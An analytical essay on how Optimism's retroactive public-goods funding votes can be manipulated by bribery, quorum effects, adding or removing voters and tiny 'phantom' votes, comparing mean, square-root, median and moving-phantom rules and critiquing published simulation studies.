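Participants in Optimism's forum discussion noticed this risk before the vote. In *Simulating RetroPGF3 Voting and Funding Allocations*, the forum users amy and ccerv1 modelled a project with 15 votes and a median of 3,677 OP. Adding two votes of 0 took it past the quorum, and it received 3,510 OP. It would have received money even with ten zeros. Voters who meant to reject a project could therefore have got it funded.

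Optimism defended the quorum as protection against collusion by a handful of badgeholders. The quorum did stop three or four friends from funding a project that nobody else had voted for, but it also made votes most valuable to projects just below the threshold. According to *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box*, 142 of the 643 projects missed either the quorum or the minimum of 1,500 OP.

Extra support can reduce a project's share of the budget once the project has passed the quorum. Suppose the organisers leave out blanks in the running example. A's four votes have a median of 25, which gives A 23.8% of the budget after rescaling. If voter 1 moves one token from C to A, A has five votes with a median of 20, and its share drops to 20.2%. A briber who paid for that token would have hurt the project. Something similar happened in Round 3 to Modular Crypto, which received 50 votes. Eighteen badgeholders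 gave it more than 25,000 OP each, but 31 smaller votes and one zero lowered its median.

Immunefi's votes in Round 3 also had a gap near the middle. It received 52 votes, including six zeros, and its median was 130,000 OP. With one zero fewer, the median would have been 165,000 OP. The median of 52 votes is the average of the middle two, so those two must have been about 95,000 and 165,000 OP. A briber could have raised the median by 35,000 OP by persuading one badgeholder to vote 165,000 instead of 95,000. That would have moved 70,000 of the badgeholder's 30 million tokens, or 0.23%. Under the mean rule, moving the same tokens would have brought Immunefi about 480 OP.

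Most projects had no such gap. A vote of 0 cost a project about 2,000 OP on average, and Nación Bankless lost only 10,000 OP to six zeros among its 40 votes. But having many votes did not guarantee stability. Solidity lost 35,000 OP to a single zero, even though it had more than 100 other votes.

### Round 4's cap

Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* (2024) keeps the rescaled median and adds a cap of 500,000 OP per project, or 5% of the round. It distributes any excess among the remaining projects in proportion to their results. Projects that end up with less than 1,000 OP get nothing, which creates another small jump in payouts.

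As with Round 3's maximum, no bribe can raise a project's funding above the cap. The cap matters most for the projects at the top of the list. GovXS calculated that without a cap, the rescaled median would have given the leading project 1.46 million OP, almost three times the maximum.

The cap also weakens attacks on large rivals. Suppose that a single project is above the cap $K$ and the budget is $B$. The other projects share $B-K$ in proportion to their medians, so each of them gets

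$$
(B-K)\,\frac{M_p}{\sum_{q\ne \text{capped}}M_q}.
$$

The capped project's own median doesn't appear in this formula. Lowering it therefore wins the briber's project nothing until the rival falls below the cap. (This follows from Optimism's instructions. The formula that Briman and colleagues print returns part of the excess to the capped project, which would take it above the cap again.)

In Round 4, badgeholders weighted measures of activity, so they could not raise one project's allocation on its own. An analyst who moves ten tokens to one project in the converted ballots is therefore calculating the cost of an attack that the voting form did not allow.

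### Moving phantoms

Rescaling also gives voters a reason to misreport. Briman and colleagues describe a voter who wants to divide the budget 57, 24 and 19. If the voter reports this truthfully, the rescaled median rule returns about 50.6, 27.6 and 21.8, which is an L1 distance of 12.9 points from the voter's preferred division. If the voter reports 60, 20 and 20 instead, the distance falls to 9.6. The voter could not gain by misreporting under the plain median, but the total would not match the budget.

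Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, found a way to fill the budget without rescaling. They built on a result from 1980 by the economist Hervé Moulin, who added fixed artificial votes, or "phantoms", to the real ones before taking a median. In their version the phantoms move. Write each real vote as a fraction of the ballot, $y_{i,p}=x_{i,p}/c$. The rule then works as follows:

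1. Add $n+1$ phantoms to the $n$ real votes on every project. The phantoms have the same positions for all projects, and they all start at 0.
2. Take the median of the $2n+1$ numbers for each project. At the start every median is 0, because the phantoms are in the majority.
3. Raise the phantoms towards 1 according to a fixed schedule, $f_0(t)\ge f_1(t)\ge\dots\ge f_n(t)$, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The medians rise with them or stay where they are.
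4. Stop at the moment $t^*$ when the medians add up to the whole budget:

$$
\sum_{p=1}^{m}\operatorname{med}\bigl(f_0(t^*),\dots,f_n(t^*),\,y_{1,p},\dots,y_{n,p}\bigr)=1 .
$$

Each project's share is its median at that moment. The sum of the medians starts at 0, changes continuously and would reach $m$ if all the phantoms arrived at 1, so it must equal 1 at some point. Briman and colleagues print a different condition, in which the phantoms and all the real votes add up to 1. That is impossible with more than one voter, because the real votes alone add up to $n$.

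The phantoms' schedule determines the rule. Under majoritarian phantoms, one phantom at a time moves from 0 to 1 while the others stay where they are. When $j$ phantoms are at 1 and the rest are still at 0, each project's median is its $j$-th smallest real vote. In the running example, the third-smallest votes are 20, 40 and 40. They add up to 100, so the process stops once the third of the six phantoms reaches 1, and A gets 20%. Freeman and colleagues prove that this rule minimises the total L1 distance to the ballots. If several divisions achieve that minimum, the rule picks the most even one.

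Under independent markets, all the phantoms except the last move together and stay evenly spaced, at $0, t, 2t, \dots, nt$, until they reach 1. In the example, the medians add up to 100% when $t$ is 12%, and the outcome is 24% for A, 40% for B and 36% for C. A gets two times 12% because exactly two voters want it to have more than 24%, and C gets three times 12% because three voters want it to have more than 36%. B's share equals an actual vote of 40%.

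Freeman and colleagues explain the same outcome as the result of a game. Each voter has one credit for every project and may spend any part of it, and the projects share the budget in proportion to the credits they receive. Voters spend on projects they consider underfunded and withhold credits from the others. The independent markets rule gives the division at which no voter can do better by spending differently.

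The cheapest bribes in the running example, in whole tokens, are:

| Rule | A's share before the bribe | Tokens to bring A to 30% | Tokens to raise A by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 50 | 50 |
| Square root | 23.6% | 34 | 58 |
| Plain or rescaled median | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Majoritarian phantoms | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Independent markets | 24% | 10 | 18 |

If the target is a share of 30%, this bribe costs no more with phantoms than under the rescaled median. Majoritarian phantoms also make one indirect attack stronger. If voter 1 moves ten tokens from C to B, the third-smallest votes add up to only 90, so a fourth phantom begins to rise. It raises the smallest project first, so the whole missing tenth of the budget goes to A. A gains 10 points although voter 1 moved no tokens to it, compared with 2.2 points under the rescaled median.

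### Strategyproof rules and cheap bribes

Every moving-phantom rule is strategyproof if voters judge an outcome by its L1 distance from the division they want. In the journal version of their paper, Freeman and colleagues give one reason voters might do so. A voter may value every token spent on a project up to some amount and none beyond it.

The proof has two steps. First, suppose that a voter misreports while the phantoms stay fixed. On each project, the false vote either leaves the median unchanged or moves it away from what the voter wants. Call the total of these harmful movements $H$. Second, the medians may no longer add up to the budget, so the phantoms shift until they do. This shift may move the outcome back towards what the voter wants, but it moves the medians by at most $H$ in total, so the voter cannot gain by misreporting.

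The proof concerns a voter who cares only about how the budget is divided, so it doesn't limit what an outsider can achieve by bribing that voter. With two projects and $2k+1$ voters, majoritarian phantoms gives the same result as the median. If $k+1$ voters put everything on A and $k$ put everything on B, A receives the whole budget. Bribing one of A's supporters to put everything on B instead would give B the whole budget.

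Under majoritarian phantoms, this one switched ballot moves the entire budget. The same switch moves only $1/n$ of the budget under the mean rule. It also moves $1/n$ under independent markets, because that rule divides the budget in proportion to each project's number of supporters when every voter backs a single project. With 145 voters and 30 million OP, the switch would move 30 million OP under majoritarian phantoms and about 207,000 OP under either of the other two rules.

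The briber can also buy only part of the ballot. If the voter moves $t$ of their $c$ tokens, A's median falls to $c-t$, and B gets $t/c$ of the budget. Each token has $n$ times the effect it would have under the mean rule. Freeman and colleagues mention a similar weakness in their conclusion. When a large electorate splits evenly between two projects, one voter can determine the outcome under majoritarian phantoms, while under independent markets one voter's influence vanishes as the electorate grows.

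Bribery under Majoritarian phantoms can also require moving many tokens. With the earlier ballots (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), the rule gives each project a third of the budget, although no voter voted for a third. The shares come from a phantom that has stopped between the real votes, so small changes to the ballots do not affect them. To gain one point for A, a briber has to move 18.7 tokens, lowering one of B's votes of 50 to 31.3, below the phantom. The mean rule would require moving three tokens.

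The upper limit for the plain median, about half the cost under the mean rule, therefore does not extend to majoritarian phantoms. The cost depends on whether a real vote or a phantom sets the project's share. This is consistent with the high bribery costs that Briman and colleagues found for majoritarian phantoms in simulations.

The main argument for strategyproof rules is that they protect honest voters. Freeman and colleagues point out that under the mean rule, a voter who wants a 60–40 split may do better by voting 100–0. Voters who report their real views then have less influence than those who exaggerate. Under a moving-phantom rule, voters cannot gain by misreporting their views. With majoritarian phantoms or independent markets, honest voters also never do worse by voting than by abstaining. GovXS adds that Optimism used the votes from each round to learn what badgeholders valued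 and to design the next round, so exaggerated votes would have led it to the wrong conclusions.

Choosing between strategyproof rules still involves a trade-off. Independent markets can return one division when every voter would prefer another. If two voters ask for (80, 20, 0) and (80, 0, 20), it returns (60, 20, 20), although both would prefer (80, 10, 10). Majoritarian phantoms avoids this, but it can leave a minority of 99 voters out of 199 with nothing. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Brandt and colleagues that every strategyproof rule sometimes either returns a division that could be improved for some voters without hurting any, or fails to divide the budget proportionally among voters who each back one project.

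Cembrano and colleagues propose a compromise called UtilProp, a moving-phantom rule that divides the budget proportionally in such cases, so one flipped ballot in the two-project example moves only $1/n$ of the money. They measure a voter's satisfaction by how much of the budget goes where the voter wanted it. On every profile, UtilProp gives voters at least as much total satisfaction as any other moving-phantom rule with this proportionality property. In the worst case, the majoritarian phantoms rule provides $n/(2\sqrt n-1)$ times as much satisfaction as UtilProp, or about six times as much with 145 voters, and no other proportional rule can guarantee a smaller ratio.

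*Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) constructs strategyproof rules that do not use moving phantoms, but Cembrano and colleagues report that none of these rules is proportional. Among the rules known so far, an organiser who wants both strategyproofness and proportional shares therefore has to use a moving-phantom rule such as independent markets or UtilProp.

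## Adding and removing voters

An outsider who cannot get anyone to change a ballot may still be able to keep an opponent from voting or bring in a supporter. In the standard model of control, which *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) also uses, the attacker is whoever oversees the election. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) describes something closer to lobbying, which requires no official position. The attacker removes voters by persuading them to abstain and adds voters by persuading people who had meant to abstain to vote.

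### The mean rule

Let a project have the share $a$ of the budget, written as a fraction, in a vote with $n$ voters. If $k$ voters who gave it nothing stay away, the project keeps all its tokens and the total shrinks from $nc$ to $(n-k)c$. Its share becomes

$$
a'=a\,\frac{n}{n-k},
$$

so a relative rise of $r$ requires

$$
k\ \ge\ n\,\frac{r}{1+r}.
$$

This is a minimum, because it assumes that every removed voter had given the project nothing. With 108 voters, as in Round 4, raising a project's share of the budget by 30% in relative terms requires removing at least 25 voters, whether the project starts with 1% of the budget or 10%.

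An added voter who gives everything to the project brings $c$ new tokens. To gain $d$, also written as a fraction of the budget, the outsider needs

$$
\frac{an+k}{n+k}\ \ge\ a+d
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
k\ \ge\ \frac{nd}{1-a-d}.
$$

For a project with 1% of the budget, a 30% relative rise means $d=0.003$. The formula gives 0.33, so one added voter is enough. That voter nearly doubles the project's share, to 1.9%.

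Removing the first opponent adds $a/(n-1)$ to the project's share, and adding the first supporter adds $(1-a)/(n+1)$. For the project with 1%, these are 0.009 and 0.908 percentage points, so adding a supporter raises the share about 97 times as much as removing an opponent. Removing an opponent has little effect here because it only makes the project's existing tokens count for more, and a small project has few tokens. The two effects are about equal for a project that already has half the budget.

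Bribing one opponent to switch a whole ballot to the project is the same as removing that opponent and adding a supporter. It raises the project's share by $1/n$, or 0.926 percentage points with 108 voters. For a small project, nearly all of that increase comes from adding the supporter rather than removing the opponent. Because the share is an average of the remaining ballots, removing voters can never raise it above the largest share that any voter gave the project. In the running example, removing voters cannot bring A above 40%, while adding two supporters brings it to 42.9%.

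### The square-root rule

Under the square-root rule, voters who spread their tokens widely have more weight in the total. A voter who divides $c$ tokens equally among 25 projects adds $\sqrt{25c}=5\sqrt c$ to the sum of roots, and one who puts everything on a single project adds only $\sqrt c$. With $R$ for the sum of all roots and $s$ for the project's share, the number of single-minded supporters needed is

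$$
k\ \ge\ \frac{R}{\sqrt c}\cdot\frac{d}{1-s-d}.
$$

If each existing voter backs 25 projects equally, $R/\sqrt c$ is $5n$, and an outsider needs five times as many supporters as under the mean rule. With 108 voters, raising a project from 1% to 11% takes 13 additions under the mean rule and 61 under the square-root rule. Both rules require at least 99 removals, because all the removed voters have the same weight. When ballots differ, it helps most to remove the opponents who spread their tokens over the most rival projects.

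### Medians

Take an odd number of votes on a project, in order from $x_{(1)}$ to $x_{(n)}$, with the median at $x_{(h)}$. If a voter from below the middle stays away, the number of votes becomes even, and the median becomes the average of $x_{(h)}$ and $x_{(h+1)}$. If a second one stays away, the median is $x_{(h+1)}$. Each removal below the middle therefore moves the median up by half a rank:

$$
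M'=
\begin{cases}
x_{(h+k/2)} & \text{if } k \text{ is even},\\[4pt]
\tfrac12\bigl(x_{(h+(k-1)/2)}+x_{(h+(k+1)/2)}\bigr) & \text{if } k \text{ is odd}.
\end{cases}
$$

Adding $k$ high votes has the same effect on the project's median as removing $k$ low ones, so the large difference between additions and removals under the mean rule does not occur under the median. Bribing a voter to move from below the median to above it shifts the median by one rank, twice as far as adding or removing one voter.

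The change in funding when the median shifts by half a rank depends on the gap between neighbouring votes. In Round 3, Immunefi's median would have been 27% higher if one voter who gave it a zero had abstained. By contrast, suppose that 88 of 108 voters give a project nothing and the rule counts their zeros. The median stays at zero until 68 of them abstain or 68 supporters join, while under the mean rule a single new supporter would bring the project almost 1% of the budget. On Round 4's actual votes, GovXS found that ten well-chosen abstentions could raise a project's funding by 30%, compared with the 25 that the mean rule would require.

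Moving-phantom rules have one more phantom than voters, so adding or removing a voter also adds or removes a phantom. Under the majoritarian phantoms rule, this change matters most when the number of voters becomes even. Each project then has two middle votes, and any amount between them is equally close to the ballots overall. The rescaled median rule takes the halfway point. The majoritarian phantoms rule starts from the lower middle votes and gives the remaining budget to the smallest projects first.

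Without voter 1, the middle votes in the running example are 20 and 30 for A, 40 and 40 for B, and 30 and 40 for C. The midpoints are 25, 40 and 35, which add up to 100, so A gets 25% under the rescaled median rule. Under majoritarian phantoms, the lower middle votes add up to 90. The moving phantom passes 20 before 30, so it raises A but not C, and the budget is full when A reaches 30%.

### Pushing rivals below a quorum

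Under Round 3's rules, a voter's absence also removed one vote from every project on that voter's ballot. An average ballot covered at least 150 projects, and any of them with exactly 17 votes would have fallen below the quorum and lost all its money. If the projects that drop out held a fraction $w$ of the budget, rescaling multiplies every remaining project's share by $1/(1-w)$. For a project's share to rise by 30% in relative terms, rivals with 23% of the budget would therefore have to drop out. In the extreme case that GovXS describes, no rival meets the quorum and one project receives the whole budget.

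Removing voters so that rival projects drop out has the same effect as deleting those projects from the ballot. *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* (2026) studies such deletions in city votes. The outsider must also keep their own project from dropping out, since the removed voters may have supported it.

Badgeholders could see which rivals were vulnerable because the voting applications showed how many ballots included each project. Optimism intended this count to signal whether a project would reach the quorum. A participant in Optimism's discussion of the round design proposed a gentler rule, under which a project with 10 to 16 votes would have received its median, capped at 30,000 OP, and one with five to nine votes would have received its median, capped at 10,000 OP. A rival that fell from 17 votes to 16 would then have lost only the part of its award above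 30,000 OP.

### Near-zero votes

Under a rule that ignores blank entries, each project's electorate is the people who voted on it. A voter who left a rival project blank can join its electorate by casting a tiny vote on it, even if no new person is admitted to the round. Yu and colleagues call this the "phantom vote attack", which is unrelated to moving phantoms.

Under a mean of non-zero votes, adding $k$ tiny votes to a rival with $n$ real ones cuts the rival's average to $n/(n+k)$ of what it was. The attacker's project then gains through rescaling. Suppose the project has 1% of the budget and each rival has 34 votes, the average in Round 3. If ten voters who had left the rivals blank gave each rival a tiny vote, each rival's average would fall to 34/44 of its former value and the project's share would rise to 1.29%. With 11 voters, the share would reach 1.32%. The attack uses almost no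 tokens and takes fewer than half as many people as the 25 removals.

Under a median of non-zero votes, the same $k$ tiny votes push the rival's median down by about $k/2$ ranks. Yu and colleagues prove this separately for odd and even numbers of votes and attackers. (When both are odd, they print the two middle votes one place too high, but their stated limit still holds.) In their example of four votes of 0 and four of 100, where the zeros count as votes, adding a ninth vote of 0 moves the median by only half a rank but takes it from 50 to 0. Removing one of the original four zeros instead raises the median to 100 and the mean to 57.1.

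Counting every blank as a zero stops the attack under the mean rule. Under the median rule, the zeros could outnumber the real votes and make the median zero, so Yu and colleagues suggest a minimum vote size instead. The attacker would then need more tokens, but perhaps not many more. If Round 3 had required at least 10,000 OP per vote, a badgeholder could still have voted the minimum on 100 rivals with 1 million of their 30 million tokens. Each such vote would have moved the median of any rival above the minimum down by half a rank in that rival's sorted votes.

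Some organisers count zeros on purpose, so that voters can reject a project. Badgeholders in Round 3 cast 788 explicit zeros, or 3.6% of all votes, according to *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box*. The first retroactive round of Filecoin, a data storage network, combined explicit zeros with a mean and a quorum of five votes. Its voter instructions, FIL-RetroPGF (2024), distinguish a blank from a 0, as Optimism's do. If the mean left out the blanks, as this distinction implies, five zeros would have halved the average of a project with five supporters without using up any votes. The ballots would not show whether those zeros were honest rejections or an attack.

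The attack can also backfire. In an example by Briman and colleagues, a tiny vote lifts a rival project over the quorum, so attackers have to avoid giving any support to rivals just below it.

### The running example

The next table gives A's share after voters 1, 2 and 3 leave in that order, or after one to three supporters join with all 100 tokens on A.

| Rule | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 1 added | 2 added | 3 added |
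|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 50% |
| Square root | 23.6% | 28.5% | 31.5% | 34.2% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 44.0% |
| Rescaled median | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Majoritarian phantoms | 20% | 30% | 30% | 35% | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Independent markets | 24% | 30% | 30% | 35% | 30% | 30% | 35% |

No other choice of voters reaches a 10-point rise with fewer people. The costs of that rise, next to the bribery costs, are:

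| Rule | Tokens moved | Voters removed | Voters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| Square root | 58 | 3 | 2 |
| Rescaled median | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Majoritarian phantoms | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent markets | 18 | 3 | 3 |

The rules rank differently from column to column. The mean rule costs five times as much to bribe as the rescaled median rule, but the two tie on removals, and the mean rule takes fewer additions. Independent markets is cheap to bribe, yet no rule in the table requires more additions or removals, partly because A starts at 24% under independent markets and has to reach 34%. If the target were 30%, one removal or one addition would be enough.

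Majoritarian phantoms has the lowest or joint-lowest cost in every column, but this no longer holds if the target is slightly higher. Both of its control costs depend on the tie-break for even numbers of voters, which brings A to exactly 30%. For a rise of 11 points instead of 10, it needs three removals or three additions, while the mean rule needs three removals but still only one addition. With only five voters, these whole-number costs are weak evidence of how the rules compare in general.

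So far, the outsider has also decided how the new voters vote. In *Coalition Tactics* (2026), a paper on parliamentary elections, the attacker instead recruits from a given pool, in which each person can have a different price. Suppose that everyone in the pool would vote like voter 5, who gives A 40 tokens and B and C 30 each. Under the mean rule, a 10-point rise for A then takes five additions instead of one, and under the square-root rule it takes 16 instead of two. The other three rules, which limit the effect of extreme votes through medians or moving phantoms, require exactly as many additions as before. Under these rules, a vote of 40 for A has the same effect as a vote of 100, because both lie above the share that A has to reach.

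### Getting voters in

Optimism made it difficult to add voters, so GovXS simulated only removals. For Round 3, Optimism planned to offer badges to 208 people. Each of the 69 voters from Round 2 received a new badge and could give another to one person of their choice. The 50 projects and people that received the most money in Round 2 could also choose one person each, as could ten people chosen by the Optimism Foundation. Optimism could revoke the badge of anyone who broke the rules.

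This system kept strangers out, but it let some interested parties choose voters legitimately. Optimism reported that past recipients had chosen 24 of the 146 badgeholders. Under the mean rule, one friendly voter can almost double the share of a project that has 1% of the budget. Under Round 3's median, an added vote mattered much less to most projects, but not to those one vote short of the quorum.

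Later rules relied less on personal invitations. According to Optimism's *Frequently Asked Questions about Citizenship*, the organisers recalculated eligibility every season. They could also review users by hand if they suspected one person of posing as several, and ask for proof of personhood.

### Keeping voters out

GovXS considered it easier to remove voters, because badgeholders had no duty to vote in every round and sometimes had good reason to abstain. Organisers usually look for suspicious ballots, and an abstention leaves no ballot to examine. Optimism Foundation's *Retro Citizen Rewards* describes a payment that rewarded voting, for badgeholders who had voted on at least 58 applications in Round 3. But a badgeholder could qualify and still leave 585 of the 643 projects blank. Under a rule that ignores blanks, skipping a project has the same effect on its median as not voting at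 all.

A conflict of interest gives a voter a respectable reason to skip a project. Under the code of conduct quoted in the forum thread *Badgeholder Conflict of Interest Disclosures*, badgeholders were to disclose conflicts before voting and not vote for organisations from which they expected money. In the same thread, one badgeholder reported abstaining in Round 2 because of a paid contract. In Round 6, the Optimism Foundation removed a project from the ballot of anyone who declared a conflict with it. The rules set penalties for voting despite a conflict, but none for declaring a conflict that did not exist.

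A project could create a real conflict by hiring a badgeholder who was likely to give it a low vote. Honest disclosures tend to hurt a project, since the people with ties to it are usually its supporters. Such disclosures also seem to have been rare. Cervone counts 19 conflicts in Round 5, compared with 2,926 votes on projects.

Outsiders would have had trouble noticing a pattern in time. The Optimism Foundation planned to publish each badgeholder's disclosures only after the Round 6 vote closed. Filecoin's organisers intended to name the projects with conflicts but not the badgeholders who declared them.

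Formal models such as the one in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) assume that the attacker knows every voter's preferences, but a real attacker may not. Optimism kept ballots private, and an attacker who removes voters at random doesn't change a project's expected share under the mean rule. In Round 3, however, badgeholders could publish lists of the amounts they suggested for each project, which gave some clues to their preferences.

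In Round 5, Optimism also assigned each voter at random to one of three categories of projects. This made it harder to get a friendly voter into a chosen category, but it left only about 37 voters in each. Under the mean rule, the minimum number of removals needed for a 30% rise within a category would have fallen from 26 to nine.

An attacker may not need to know individual ballots if a whole group votes differently from the rest. The organisers of Round 5 classed 56 voters as experts and 55 as non-experts. Cervone recalculated the results using only the experts' ballots and found that go-ethereum, a program for running the Ethereum network, would have received 146,000 OP more than its actual award of about 235,000 OP. Someone with a stake in go-ethereum could have publicly urged non-experts to leave technical projects to people who understood them, and this would have sounded like the same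 sensible advice a disinterested badgeholder might give.

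## What simulations of Optimism's voting rules found

The cost of an attack depends on the profile, so a comparison of voting rules should cover many profiles. Two teams generated artificial ballots and simulated attacks on them. In autumn 2024, GovXS compared the rules of Optimism's Rounds 1 to 4 and concluded that the square-root rule was the most resistant. In a later paper, the same four researchers (Briman and colleagues) added the majoritarian phantoms rule to the comparison and ranked it first. Yu and colleagues, at Stanford University, compared three simpler rules and found the square-root rule far more resistant than the mean and the median.

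| | GovXS | Briman and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial voters | 40 | 40 | 133 |
| Projects | 63 | 145 | 374 |
| Tokens | 8 million | 8 million | 1,000, as an example |
| Runs per experiment | 30 or 100 | 10 or 100 | 10,000 |
| Real ballots | Round 4 (108 voters, 230 projects, 10 million OP) | Round 4 (108 voters, 229 projects, 8 million OP) | none |
| Rules | square root, mean, quorum median, capped median | the same four and majoritarian phantoms | square root, mean, rescaled median |

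The winners differ partly because only Briman and colleagues tested majoritarian phantoms. Several reported numbers also don't measure what their names suggest, and correcting this changes some of the rankings.

### The artificial ballots

GovXS and Briman and colleagues generated ballots in the same way. Their program draws one division of the budget at random, with every possible division equally likely, and treats it as the voters' shared view. It then draws a separate division for each voter and averages it with the shared one to produce that voter's ballot. With 63 projects, the average project gets 1.6% of the tokens, and the project most favoured by the shared view typically gets about 4.5%.

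Voters on such ballots largely agree, so the gaps between neighbouring votes on a project are small. Every voter also gives something to every project, so Round 3's quorum of 17 has no effect among 40 artificial voters. The "quorum median" in these simulations is therefore the same as the rescaled median.

For each voter, Yu and colleagues drew a number for every project from a Pareto distribution, in which a few numbers are much larger than the rest, and scaled the numbers to add up to 100%. They wanted to imitate voters who have time to study only a few projects and who tend to follow one another. Each simulated voter does have favourites, but they are independent of other voters' favourites, so no project becomes popular with many voters at once, and each project starts with about 0.27% of the budget.

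### What one voter can gain

To measure voter extractable value, GovXS let one voter put 90% to 99% of their tokens on a single project, and tried different pairs of voter and project to find the best one. The table gives the results over 30 runs as percentages of the budget. The last column gives an estimate, based on each rule's formulas, of how many points one such voter can add to a project's share on ballots of this kind.

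| Rule | Average reported | Highest reported | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1.50% | 1.61% | 0.3 to 0.4 points |
| Mean | 3.27% | 3.53% | 2.2 to 2.5 points |
| Quorum median | 2.98% | 6.33% | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| Capped median | 2.48% | 4.74% | 0.1 to 0.2 points |

The percentages that GovXS reports as "extractable funding" can't be the attacker's gain, although the term suggests that. Under the mean rule, one of 40 voters controls only 2.5% of the budget and so can't gain 3.27%. The percentages don't match the L1 distance between the outcomes either, because an attack of this size would change the outcome by at least 4.4 points.

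The project's new share does fit. Under the mean rule, an attacker gains most by switching to a project they had given almost nothing, usually one that the shared view ranks low. Such a project starts with about 0.8% of the budget, and one voter can raise it to about 3.2%. GovXS also found that extractable value falls as the number of projects rises. This is true of a project's new share, because projects start smaller when there are more of them. But under the mean rule, one ballot adds the same amount however many projects there are. Briman and colleagues plot the new allocation and the change in separate graphs.

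Subtracting the starting share increases the square-root rule's advantage over the mean rule from about two to one in GovXS's numbers to about seven to one, and moves the median rules from the bottom of the ranking to the top. One voter can shift a project's median by only one place in the order of votes, which changes the median very little when ballots are this similar. The maximum of 6.33% probably belongs to a project that was already large, since the largest project in such a profile typically starts at about 5% under the rescaled median.

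Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that a lone voter can do less under the median than under the mean. They measured the effect of an attack with a distortion score. If $s_p$ is a project's share before the attack and $s'_p$ its share afterwards, both as percentages, then

$$
\text{score}=100\cdot\frac{\sum_p (s_p-s'_p)^2}{\sum_p s_p^2}.
$$

In simulated "voter attacks", the mean rule scored between 0.4 and 0.5, and the median scored between 0.04 and 0.07. The square-root rule scored between 0.013 and 0.018, even with two voters colluding.

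The printed formulas for the mean and the median replace all 133 ballots, but the scores are consistent with a single attacker. If the voters share 1,000 tokens, each has about 7.5. The attacker leaves 0.01 tokens on each of the 373 other projects, or 3.73 in total, so only about half the ballot goes to the favourite. The favourite gains about a third of a point, which gives a score between 0.4 and 0.5. If all 133 voters had backed their own favourites the same way, the score would have been about 70.

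The score also exaggerates differences between rules because it squares the changes. A voter who put a whole ballot on one project would add about 0.7 points to its share under the mean rule and 0.04 under the square-root rule. The first gain is nearly 20 times the second, but its score would be more than 300 times as high.

Yu and colleagues also compared each rule's outcome, before any attack, with the simple totals of the ballots. The mean rule matches the totals exactly, while the square-root rule differs from them by 1.38 because it evens out the shares. Adopting the square-root rule therefore changes the outcome about three times as much as a lone attacker does under the mean rule. This counts against the square-root rule for anyone who regards the totals as the right outcome.

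### Random changes to one ballot

GovXS tested expected deviation by picking a voter at random and changing their vote to a random value. The median L1 change in the outcome was 51,929 OP under the mean rule and 23,345 OP under the square-root rule. The changes under the two median rules were closer to the square-root rule's figure than to the mean rule's.

Under the mean rule, the outcome changes by exactly $1/n$ of the change in the ballots, so the rule's result is the size of the random change divided by 40. Its deviation of 51,929 OP is 0.65% of the budget, which means the typical random change moved about 13% of one voter's tokens. The square-root rule's result is 45% as large as the mean rule's, close to the 50% that its formula gives for small changes to evenly spread ballots.

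### Round 4's cap

GovXS repeated the test of extractable value on the real Round 4 ballots. It reports that under the quorum median, one voter who knew all the other ballots could have extracted more than 1.47 million of the 10 million OP. The cap of 500,000 OP per project limited this amount, and GovXS calls the cap "a great decision".

The 1.47 million OP is again a project's total rather than the attacker's gain. GovXS had earlier calculated that the leading project would have received 1,457,783 OP with no cap and no attack. If the attack helped the same project, it added only about 12,000 OP, or less than 1%. Under the mean rule, one of the 108 voters could have moved up to 92,600 OP to any project.

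The cap would have cut the leading project's funding by about 958,000 OP with or without an attacker. It would also have removed any reason to attack on that project's behalf. An attacker would have had to choose a project below 500,000 OP instead, and GovXS's figure doesn't show how much such a project could have gained. A project that ended at the cap would have gained 10,000 OP if it had started at 490,000, but 450,000 OP if it had started at 50,000.

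The results on artificial ballots are even weaker evidence about the cap. In those simulations, 500,000 OP was 6.25% of the budget, and the highest share without a cap was 6.33%. The cap could have lowered that maximum by only 0.08 percentage points, yet the reported maximum for the capped median is 1.59 points lower and the average is half a point lower. The two rules are otherwise almost identical on these ballots, so GovXS most likely tested them on different random ballots. If so, differences of half a point between other rules in the table could also be due to chance.

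Yu and colleagues did not simulate a cap. They suspect it works much like quadratic voting, which they think is easier to explain to voters.

### Did the simulations find the cheapest bribe?

In GovXS's bribery experiment, the square-root rule was the most expensive to attack, and the capped median also did well. Under both rules, raising a project's funding by more than about 14% took all 8 million tokens on average. For the capped median, this probably means the attack failed. If the target lay above the cap, a program that stops when it runs out of tokens would record 8 million as the cost.

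For the square-root rule, 8 million cannot be the smallest number of tokens a briber must move, because moving all 8 million to one project would give it the whole budget. Switching 23 of the 40 ballots entirely to an average project would add about 15 percentage points to its share. If the 14% is a relative rise, from 1.6% of the budget to 1.8%, switching one ballot is enough.

GovXS describes the cost as "additional votes", so its program may have added tokens instead of moving them. If the 40 voters together put 8 million new tokens on an average project, on top of the 8 million already in the vote, the square-root rule would give that project about 12% of the budget, which is much closer to GovXS's ceiling.

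Briman and colleagues describe the cost as a price per token reallocated. They tried targets from 1% to 30%, with ten trials for each, and report that majoritarian phantoms had the highest bribery cost. They show the costs only in graphs, without the exact values. Neither their paper nor GovXS's report explains how the program searched for the lowest-cost set of changes.

On these ballots, the true minimum cost of bribery is unlikely to be higher under majoritarian phantoms than under the mean rule. The medians add up to only about 85% of the budget, so majoritarian phantoms fills the gap by raising each project's share to its 25th or 26th smallest vote, or between them. To increase that share further, a briber has to lift at most 16 of the 40 votes, while under the mean rule the votes must rise by a total of 40 times the increase. For small targets, the cost should therefore be at most about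 40% of the mean rule's. On the Round 4 ballots, where the medians add up to 91.5% of the budget, it should be at most about half.

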